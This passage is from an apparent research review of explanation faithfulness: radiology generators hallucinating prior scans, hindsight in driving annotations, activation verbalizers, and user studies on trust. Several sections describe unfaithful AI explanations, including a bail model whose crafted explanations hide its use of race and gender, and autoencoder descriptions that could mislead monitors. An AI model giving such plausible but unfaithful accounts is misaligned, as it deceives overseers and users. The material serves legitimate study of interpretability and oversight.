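Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports often include words like "unchanged" and "worse". A report generator that learns from these reports but receives only the current image is in much the same position as the focused-view generator. But the report generator's text describes a patient rather than explaining an action, so the resulting error is a false or unsupported claim about the patient's history.

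Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, found that 76% of the reports in a large public collection contained at least one of 18 keywords that can signal a comparison with an earlier scan. The share of reports that make such a comparison is probably lower, since "degenerative changes" in a spine, for example, need not refer to an earlier scan. Systems trained on the collection wrote, for example, that part of the chest was "unchanged" when they had no earlier scan.

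Ramesh and colleagues addressed the problem by cleaning the training data. They trained a classifier to mark which words to keep or remove, which cut the number of keywords by 68%. A system retrained on the cleaned reports scored slightly higher on all three of their measures. However, they had also removed comparisons from the reports used for scoring, so a system that made fewer comparisons was likely to match them better.

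Deleting words also did some damage. In one report, a finding might have resulted from radiation treatment, but a recurrence of cancer "cannot be excluded". The classifier removed the radiation explanation and left the fragment "however, of malignancy cannot be excluded".

In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the method. A model that has never learned to make comparisons cannot report a real change when a doctor supplies an earlier scan. They leave the training data unchanged and instead adjust the model's internal signals while it writes. To find the right adjustment, they compare the signals for pairs of reports on the same image, one with historical language and one without, and try to separate the historical style from the medical content.

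The adjustment can be switched off when an earlier scan is available. In one model, the adjustment lowered a score for references to earlier scans from 0.237 to 0.189 and raised a measure of correct clinical findings from 0.224 to 0.321. A second model with a different design was harder to adjust this way.

Another option is to give the generator the information the radiologist had. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model on single images and another with additional views, the reason for the scan, technical details and any earlier studies. They then tested both without the extra information and counted the reports containing words that suggest a comparison.

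| Part of the report | Trained on single images | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (the summary) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The second version's training examples included cases with and without earlier scans, so it could learn when a comparison was appropriate. The averaging result predicts this, because a generator that receives the information the words depend on no longer has to average over it. The counts are rough because the word list includes "new" and "increased", which can have other uses, but the list was the same for both versions.

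More context also made the task harder for some models. When given all the context, one of the three models that Kang and colleagues tested often reduced its summary to a single word, such as "Pneumonia".

The problem persists in late 2026. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), two physicians found unsupported comparisons in the generated reports, although a system that retrieves supporting material made fewer than the baseline. The paper calls for a larger, blinded study before anyone makes clinical claims.

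### Hindsight in driving data

People who annotate a video can also see what happens after the action they are explaining. Kim and colleagues built their driving explanations from BDD-X, a set of nearly 7,000 videos. Annotators took the role of a driving instructor and wrote what the driver was doing and why. They could stop the video and move backward and forward through it, so an annotator could write that a car slowed "because a pedestrian is crossing" even if the pedestrian stepped out only after the car began to slow.

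How often this happened is unknown. The explainer that learned from these sentences receives a whole stretch of video, so it may have the later frames too. The driving controller does not get those frames, so an explanation can fit the video available to the annotator and the explainer but still cite something the controller had not yet received.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model that writes its reasoning before it plans a path, identifies this problem in existing data sets. Their annotations sometimes give causes that appear only later in the video, because annotators usually see all of it. NVIDIA's own labelling procedure separates what annotators may cite from what they may watch:

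1. Someone marks a moment when the car is about to react to something, typically half a second before its behaviour changes.
2. The annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever might influence the decision, such as a red light or a stopped car.
3. The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the car did, and writes a reason that uses only the items on the list, along with route instructions or traffic rules where they apply.

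The driving model also receives two seconds of history, so the annotators' evidence covers the same period as the model's. Under the guidelines, if nothing on the list accounts for the decision, annotators should mark the cause as "unobserved" and briefly say why. This option is useful because annotators who must always give a reason may make one up. A second annotator checks every example, and experienced auditors review 10% to 20% of them.

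People labelled only a small part of the data. NVIDIA used models such as GPT-5 to label the rest, and instructed them to look for causes in the first two seconds. An instruction is a weaker safeguard than a separate first stage, because a model may not follow it.

In a test on 2,000 examples, the structured explanations scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones for correct cause and effect. GPT-5 scored them using a series of true-or-false questions, and its verdicts matched people's 92% of the time. The structured procedure also included a fixed list of driving decisions and a rule against irrelevant details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit. GPT-5 may also have favoured explanations from models like itself.

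### What could work for Frogger

The closest equivalent of NVIDIA's procedure would be to let people play on the full board and have separate annotators explain the recorded moves from the 7×7 window alone. Limiting the players to the window would change their moves as well as their explanations. The annotators would need an "unobserved" option for moves that make no sense from the window, such as a step towards a log that only the player could see.

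Filtering the existing sentences would take less work. A program could discard any rationale that mentions a truck or a log when the window contains none. But it would probably keep "nothing was coming from either side", which mentions no object but still makes a claim about squares outside the window. The generator could then learn to say this even when a truck is coming.

The complete-view generator already has the wider view proposed as the third remedy. It sees the same board the players saw, so it has much less to guess, although the players also remembered earlier moves and had watched how fast the logs were moving. What it says about a log is therefore more likely to be true. But if the policy sees only the window, a log outside it still cannot be the reason for the move.

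Restricting the annotators avoids that error, but they would still have to guess which of the visible objects had influenced the policy.

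## What happens when the explainer knows more than the model it explains?

Researchers can study a language model's internal computation by copying the numbers it produces while processing a text and having a second model describe them in words. The second model receives no more information about the current situation than the first, but it has facts stored from its own training. It can add those facts to its description, much as a complete-view generator can mention a truck outside the frog's view.

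### How one model describes another

The model under study is the target, which takes the place of the policy, and the explainer is the verbalizer. For every token it reads, the target computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. Each list is an activation. Researchers turn activations into text in four steps:

1. The target reads a text, such as a sentence about the United States.
2. The researchers copy its activations from one layer, either for one token or for the whole text.
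3. They insert the activations into the verbalizer, in places where it would normally process words, and add a question such as "What currency does this country use?"
4. The verbalizer writes an answer.

Suppose the answer is "the dollar". The target may have recalled the dollar while reading, in which case the verbalizer could find it in the activations. But the verbalizer may also have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge. The answer is correct either way, but in the second case it shows only what text the target had read, which the researchers already knew.

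Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of the two was happening in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They tested Patchscopes, which gives a single activation to an untrained verbalizer, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and then gives it the activations for the whole text. In the main experiments, the target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model, either Llama 3.1 or Ministral.

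### A baseline without activations

Li and colleagues asked an ordinary copy of the model the same questions, giving it the text but no activations. The six kinds of question included which country a dish comes from, which sport an athlete plays and which company makes a product.

| Method | What it receives | Share correct, Llama 3.1 | Share correct, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations for the whole text | 0.64 | 0.61 |
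| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | The text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the baseline did at least as well as both methods, even though Patchscopes had an easier test. It made one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer, and any correct attempt counted. With Llama 3.1, LIT beat the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59). The activations may have contributed to this gain, but it could also come from LIT's training in short answers, since the scoring covered only the first 20 tokens.

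The verbalizers may still have used information the target had computed. These questions can't test whether they did, because a model can answer them without any access to the target.

The activations also contain enough of the text to make the second explanation realistic. Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from its activations. An ordinary Llama 3.1 then answered the questions using only the reconstructed text, and its scores also averaged 0.64. Reconstructions from a single activation were poorer, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on only half of the question types.

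### Facts about people who do not exist

Two copies of one model contain the same information, so a correct answer could have come from either copy. Li and colleagues therefore gave the target model information that no other model could have. They invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained the target on made-up biographies and interviews. They call the resulting set of questions PersonaQA.

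In the first version, the facts fit the names, so a model can often guess someone's country from their name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. When the verbalizer read activations from a target that had learned only the shuffled facts, its answers still matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It was apparently reporting what the names suggested. In the third version, both the names and the facts were fantasy. LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every kind of question, although the target had learned the facts.

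A verbalizer that knows more than its target is more worrying than one that knows less, because the latter's failure is at least visible. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy version with 200 people and trained the verbalizer on it. They then paired this verbalizer with a target that had learned the same facts and with an ordinary Llama 3.1 that had not been trained on facts about these people. The table averages the scores over the six kinds of question.

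| Who knows the fantasy facts | Patchscopes | LIT | A faithful verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target (original version) | 0.00 | 0.00 | Above 0 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 | Above 0 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0 |

When only the verbalizer had the facts, the individual scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. All of them should have been zero, because the target had none of the facts. The verbalizer recovered a name from the activations and supplied the rest itself. Its scores were slightly higher than when the target also had the facts, so there is no sign that the target's knowledge contributed anything.

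Some of these hits may be lucky guesses, because the larger version has at most ten possible answers for each kind of question and Patchscopes gets many attempts. But a lucky guess is no more faithful than a remembered fact, because the verbalizer is still choosing from a list, such as one of fantasy foods, that the target was never exposed to.

### How far the comparison with Frogger goes

This experiment works like the outside-the-window test, with the verbalizer's knowledge in place of the hidden truck. The facts the verbalizer adds, such as a person's favourite food, may be true, but the model it describes never had them.

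A designer can cut the Frogger generator's input down to a 7×7 window in a few lines of code, but nobody can restrict a language model's knowledge this way, because the model learned about dollars and how to write English from the same training. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model knows, either, as they do for the squares the frog receives. Using invented people makes the boundary of the model's knowledge clear again, but only for the invented facts.

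The verbalizer has one advantage over both Frogger generators: it receives signals from inside the model it explains. If two target models reach the same answer in different ways, their activations differ, so the verbalizer could in principle tell them apart.

### Attempts to build a better verbalizer

There is some evidence that a verbalizer can recover facts that its target learned but it did not. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples, made up of questions about a target's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after an activation. They then rebuilt PersonaQA with shuffled facts, trained targets but not verbalizers on it, and gave each target only a person's name to read. On open questions, accuracy was about 5% for untrained verbalizers, about 14%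 for fully trained ones, and 35% for a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5.

Since neither the name nor the verbalizer's own knowledge could supply the answers, the improvement probably came from the targets. The scores are low, but this may be partly because the facts are hard to find in the activations. In Li and colleagues' experiment where both models knew the fantasy facts, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations averaged only about 25%. A more serious weakness is that activation oracles often guess wrongly with no sign of uncertainty.

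In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace part of the oracle's guessing to its training questions. Many were about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, so training rewarded the oracle for recovering the text or making something up. To produce new questions, the researchers have a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The question should be hard to answer from the earlier text, but the target's activations might already contain the answer. On their own benchmark, where chance is zero, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

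The improved oracles still often make things up, but sampling several answers helps. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that the target had learned to hint at but never output. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only if at least eight out of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement doesn't always protect against unfaithful answers, because a verbalizer that has learned a fact about a fantasy person could give the same unfaithful answer all ten times.

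In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to rebuild the text from an activation without seeing any question, and another to answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. Readers can then check whether a fact in an answer appears in the rebuilt text or came from somewhere else. This approach recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points more often. It also invented patients' names far less often in tests on clinical summaries.

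The method aims to recover the input, so in the PersonaQA setting, a perfect reconstruction would contain the person's name and nothing about their favourite food, even if the target had that information. This design makes added facts easier to catch, but it isn't meant to show what the target itself contributed.

### True accounts and close false ones

Natural language autoencoders take another approach. A verbalizer describes an activation in English, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction points in nearly the same direction as the original, which pushes the verbalizer to describe what is in the activation.

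*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "copyright" whenever the activation was about trademarks and "trademark" whenever it was about copyright, and the reconstructor reversed the swap. The score would stay the same, but anyone who took the descriptions literally would be misled.

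In October 2026 Denamganaï tested how much language models and automatic scorers, standing in for human readers, could learn from the descriptions. The test used the released autoencoders for two targets, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and just under a hundred real conversations for each. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation and up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims. The readers had to rank the true account above the false ones.

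Some true accounts stand out without any evidence, for instance because all the false ones share an odd phrase. So Denamganaï also ran each reader with a description from a different conversation and measured the improvement over that floor:

gain = (A − F) / (1 − F)

A is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one, and F is that share when the description is wrong. If A is 0.615 and F is 0.56, the gain is about 12%.

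Readers were good at telling which conversation a description came from. When the false options were accounts of other conversations, gains for Qwen were 58% to 74%. When the options were close variants of the true account, a language model reading the descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. A comparable Frogger rationale would let people pick out the right board from several but barely help them say whether the car was on the left or the right.

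An activation oracle did no better, with a gain of 19% for Gemma. Its prompt, "Describe this text", was general and was not one of its training questions, so a more specific question might have helped.

All of these accounts described the content of a conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. A verbalizer would be more useful if it reported facts about the target's processing that readers can't determine from the conversation. Denamganaï therefore also added hints to multiple-choice questions and reran the target without them to see whether the hint had caused its answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

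*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result in more natural cases. The researchers searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

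A strong language model then had to predict the effects of such edits. It did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or a third tool that reads activations than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions presented that part of the prompt as a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

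### Measuring what an explanation is worth

A language model that explains its own answers has the same information as the policy, so it can't cite a fact that the policy lacks. It can still cite information that it didn't use, just as a rationale for the frog's move could mention a visible car that had no effect on the move.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure whether such explanations help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, which is a test of simulatability. A predictor sees a question and the model's answer, and guesses how the model will answer a related question. It guesses once without the model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

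NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG is 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%, which means the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean the explanations made no difference, and a negative score would mean they made predictions worse.

Dividing by 1 − A₀ adjusts for some models being easier to predict from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations added slightly more accuracy than Claude Opus 4.5's (7.5 points against 7.4), but Opus has the higher NSG (28.4% against 26.8%) because it left less room for improvement.

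Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most pairs described two real people who differed in at most two respects and asked for a yes-or-no judgement about each, such as whether the person has heart disease. One dataset contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. NSG, averaged over five predictor models, ranged from 11% to 36.5% across the 18 models.

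This is better evidence of faithfulness than any rating of how convincing an explanation sounds, because the predictors could be wrong and often were. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

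The average also combines very different results across subjects. NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations lowered it to −30.4%.

Part of the gain may have little to do with the model's real reasons. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 18.2% after reading the explanation. Any sensible explanation might correct some of this bias by making the answer look more settled.

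### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider?

Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, then measuring NSG again. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across five families, the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, and every difference was statistically significant.

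The lead is real, but explanations from outside the model still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Predictors seem to be helped mostly by information about a reasonable way to judge the case, which any capable model could give. For the same reason, a complete-view rationale can be useful without being faithful, as long as the policy behaves reasonably.

The outsiders in this test were also at a disadvantage, because each had explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and had no examples of how the target behaved in other cases. The lead could therefore come from the target's habits. If a model tends to give more weight to age than other models do, that tendency may affect both its explanation and its next answer, whether or not it has any insight into how it reached the first one.

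A stricter test trains an outside model to explain the target just as the target is trained to explain itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states the privileged access hypothesis, which is that models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain those computations. The target's advantage would come from information about its own internals that the outside model lacks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) lists privileged access among the core hypotheses of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

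Li, Guo and colleagues found support for this idea in results first published in November 2025. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". An explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. Training on this task raised the share of Qwen3-8B's predictions that were completely right from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached 58.1%.

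In August 2026 Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to ordinary prompts would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

| What the explainer has to do | Who the outsider is | Lead of the model itself |
|---|---|---|
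| Explain a yes-or-no judgement | A model that gave the same answer, with no training about the target | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | A model trained on the same data about the target | 25 points of accuracy |
| Predict the effect of editing an ordinary prompt | A model trained on the same data about the target | None found |

The two training studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of prediction. Qwen can predict what it would answer without a hint by working out its own answer to the question, while Llama has to learn from examples where Qwen's answers differ from its own. This shortcut is much less useful for ordinary prompts. For example, whether new parameter names would prevent a coding mistake depends on what caused the mistake and how often it would occur over many responses. If this is right, a model has an advantage when it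 can repeat the task, but may be no better than a well-informed outsider at identifying what in the situation influenced it. The August result covers only two fairly small models, so larger models may still be better at this than an outsider.

Another experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues suggests that other models can sometimes share the target's advantage. The explainers received a pattern from inside the target, Llama 3.1 8B, and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. The target scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9. The 70B model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's activations into its format. For this task, familiarity with the format seems to matter more than being the same model, and a trained layer can provide much of that familiarity.

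Nobody appears to have combined the strengths of these tests. An experimenter could train a separate explainer on a model's past judgements about patients, have it explain new judgements, and compare the NSG of its explanations with that of the model's own. If the model's lead of 1.7 to 4.3 points disappeared, a separate explainer trained on the model's past judgements would be as good a source of reasons as the model itself.

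## Do richer rationales help people understand an agent, or only trust it more?

Extra detail can do either, depending largely on what the detail is about. The research is hard to interpret because many studies merge four outcomes that can change separately. In Frogger, a researcher could measure them with questions like these:

| Outcome | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Liking | Which of these rationales would you rather have? |
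| Trust | Would you bet on this frog to get across? |
| Understanding | How does the frog decide when to step aside? |
| Prediction and correction | What will it do on this new board, and what would you change to keep it from getting hit? |

Only the last two have right and wrong answers. Trust can be misplaced, but someone's level of trust doesn't show whether it is. Researchers also often ask people how well they think they understand a system, and people can be wrong about that. The Frogger studies measured liking, trust and this perceived understanding. Ehsan and colleagues report that the complete view made people more confident that they could follow the agent's thought process, but they did not test whether people could follow it.

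### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two ways an explanation can be rich. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how accurately each part of the explanation describes the system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation covers.

Their system recommended music. It chose artists by finding 15 people with similar tastes among about 200,000 listeners, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

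| Soundness / completeness | Reason given for each song | Other information that varied | Participants' understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Examples of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and an overview of its method | Three of the four best scores |
| Low / high | A single feature, such as loudness | The same | Second-best average |
| Medium / medium | One tree that approximated the 100 | Ten similar listeners and the system's certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
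| High / low | Examples of the real trees | Five similar listeners | Among the worst |

The scores compare how many correct and incorrect things each person said about the recommender, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the best was 8.4. People in the two high-completeness groups averaged 5.5 correct and 4.6 incorrect mentions of the features the system used, while the others averaged 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect. The high-completeness groups also found the explanations more worth the effort than the others did. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium group to do best and the richest explanations to overload people.

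In one study, completeness appeared to matter more than soundness for people's mental models, meaning their internal pictures of how the system works. This finding is tentative because the study was qualitative and each group had only four or five people.

High soundness without completeness helped little. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the complicated trees drew attention away from the other sheets. They note that people who received the real trees looked at the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for the low-soundness group. But half of the people with the real trees never received an overview, which could by itself explain the difference.

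Trust and understanding followed different patterns. The group given explanations with low soundness and high completeness had the second-best understanding but the three lowest trust scores. One member could not see why the explanation kept using loudness and nothing else. Yet people could not tell whether an explanation lacked soundness or completeness, and their separate ratings of the two differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The distrust may have come from the repetition, and readers would not get that warning from a rationale generator that produces a different, sensible reason for every move.

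### More about the system or more about the world

The completeness that Kulesza and colleagues varied was how much people learned about the system. This differs from the complete view, which gives the explanation generator more information about the world around the agent.

The frog might follow the rule "go up if the square ahead is free, otherwise go left if that square is free, otherwise go right". When it steps right, the explanation "the square ahead was taken" is sound but leaves out the check on the left. "The squares ahead and to the left were taken, and I don't check any others" is sound and covers the whole rule. Mentioning a truck on the far side of the board would make the explanation richer but no more complete, because the rule doesn't use the truck's position. If the explanation presents the truck as the agent's reason, it is also unsound.

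A complete explanation of an agent with a small window would include the window's size. All 17 people in the music study received the equivalent, a list of every song feature the recommender could use. Neither Frogger generator gave people comparable information.

A complete-view rationale can therefore score low on both soundness and completeness, a combination the music study did not include. If that study's results apply to Frogger at all, they support telling people more about the policy rather than showing the explainer more of the board.

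### Detail that helped people fix a robot

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* showed that some detail about the world does help people. Its 70 participants watched a simulated robot try to move an object, such as a carton of milk, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each attempt failed, and participants had to identify the cause and choose a remedy. They did this for six failures without any explanation, then for twelve more with one of five treatments.

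One group received no explanation. Another learned only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. A third also learned the context, namely that the object was "hidden from view". The remaining two groups each received one of these two explanations, plus the last action the robot had completed.

People who received context improved more at identifying causes than people who learned only about actions (p = .014) or received no explanation (p = .0012). If the groups were equal in size, these advantages are roughly 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations, which are large. Context also helped people choose a remedy, by about one standard deviation compared with no explanation (p = .007). Information about past actions also helped people identify causes, compared with no explanation (p = .003).

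Length alone is unlikely to explain this. In the published example, the explanation with context but no history has 13 words, and the one with history but no context has 16. But the main tests pool the two groups with context and compare them with the two without, and the explanations with context are longer on average. Comparing the context-only and history-only explanations directly would better separate the effect of content from that of length.

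The researchers then adapted the Frogger generator to write explanations with both context and history. After training on failures in a kitchen, it produced exactly the right explanation for about 82% of the failures in an unfamiliar office. In a second study, with 41 people, these explanations helped participants identify causes better than no explanation did (p = .0005), and did not differ significantly from handwritten ones. Their benefit for choosing remedies narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

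"Hidden from view" is an unusual context because it concerns something the robot failed to see. A person looking at the scene from several angles may well see the milk and wonder why the robot doesn't pick it up. The explanation uses information outside the robot's camera view to tell the person what the robot was missing. A complete-view rationale that cites a distant truck as the frog's reason instead hides what the frog was missing, because it suggests that the frog had seen the truck.

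### Describing an agent and predicting it

People who can describe an agent well may still predict it badly. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) measured both abilities in 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, explained their prediction, and then saw what it did.

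One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's values. A third saw bars that split each action's expected reward into six parts, such as points for damaging an enemy fort and points lost for damaging a friendly one. The fourth saw both. The maps and bars came from the agent's own calculations, so they were much sounder explanations than a Frogger rationale.

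At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions against four ideas, one of which was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Only the group given both explanations did significantly better than the group given none. This supports richer explanations, but it does not prove that either explanation was useless on its own.

The combined explanation also required disproportionately more mental effort. In some situations, the students who saw it predicted the agent's next action less accurately than every other group. Anderson and colleagues had designed the game to keep each decision small and easy to follow, so the problem might be worse in a more complicated environment.

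*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) cites other evidence that length can hinder prediction. In a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people were less accurate at working out a model's output when its explanation was longer. A test of the complete view should therefore include both predictions and descriptions, rather than assume that one can stand in for the other.

### More words, more confidence

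*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of explanation length more directly than any of these studies. In one experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now well out of date, but the experiment studied how people read explanations.

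The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Different people saw the same question and answer with explanations of different lengths, so any difference in their confidence came from the explanation.

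Long explanations produced more confidence than short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. Short explanations produced more confidence than the nine-word statements, with a Bayes factor above 100.

The extra confidence did not reflect better judgement. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often people gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements, where guessing would give 0.5. The Bayes factor was 0.23, moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

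Brief statements of the model's confidence were more useful. Each model had assigned a probability to its answer before writing its explanation. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an explainer that reports its confidence accurately by keeping only the cases in which "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched that probability. People who read these explanations were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than people who read the models' default explanations. They did not get better at answering the questions themselves, probably because most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

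These explanations supported answers to exam and trivia questions rather than describing how an agent chose a move. Still, the experiment gives good reason to suspect that the longer river rationales in Frogger would have raised confidence even if a generator with a narrow view had produced the extra words.

Longer text can also accompany worse performance. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people who received a single comprehensive answer, as from an ordinary chatbot, got the lowest grades. The other groups usually received one or two paragraphs at a time, but they also got features such as guided hints, so the shorter text may not explain their higher grades.

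### Reasons that people want to hear

The choice of facts in an explanation, like its length, can increase trust without improving understanding. Lakkaraju and Bastani varied which facts an explanation mentioned. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the person will flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and missed court dates, and objected most to race and gender.

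The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They also built three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
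|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

The three explanations gave the same prediction as the model in 97.3% to 98.9% of cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement fidelity. An explanation can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons, because facts about people tend to occur together. In their simplest example, two numbers are always equal. The model's prediction depends on whether the second number is at least zero, while the explanation applies the same test to the first. Their predictions always match, but the explanation is based on a number that the model does not use. The bunched cars and the hidden truck created the same problem for the frog.

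Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The jump from about 10% to 70% or more is much harder to attribute to chance, but it came from leaving out what people objected to. The study is therefore stronger evidence about concealment than about adding attractive but irrelevant reasons. Only the smaller difference came from something like a complete-view rationale that adds a truck the policy never saw.

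Warning the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes, evidently did not prevent the effect. Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model interactively, and only one trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but six people are too few to settle whether interaction solves the problem.

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, whereas Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, describe harm that designers do not intend, such as misplaced trust or an inflated idea of what the system can do. Their example is the robot from *The Who in XAI* that displayed unlabelled Q-values. Some people with an AI background could not make sense of the numbers but still took them as a sign of logical thinking and expected to be able to act on them later. Some people without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because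 they could not understand it.

This evidence consists mostly of people's comments, and the robot still ranked last overall. But the case shows that people can misplace their trust even when an explanation is drawn from the policy's own values. The numbers were accurate, but they didn't support the conclusions people drew from them.

### Why people keep asking for detail

The preference for the complete view in Frogger fits a wider pattern. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, showed 32 people summaries or detailed accounts of the data behind AI systems. Some versions presented everything at once, and others let people open more information when they wanted it (progressive disclosure).

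Detailed explanations increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding. People preferred them even though they took more mental effort, which was moderate at 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the effort, although people felt they learned more with it.

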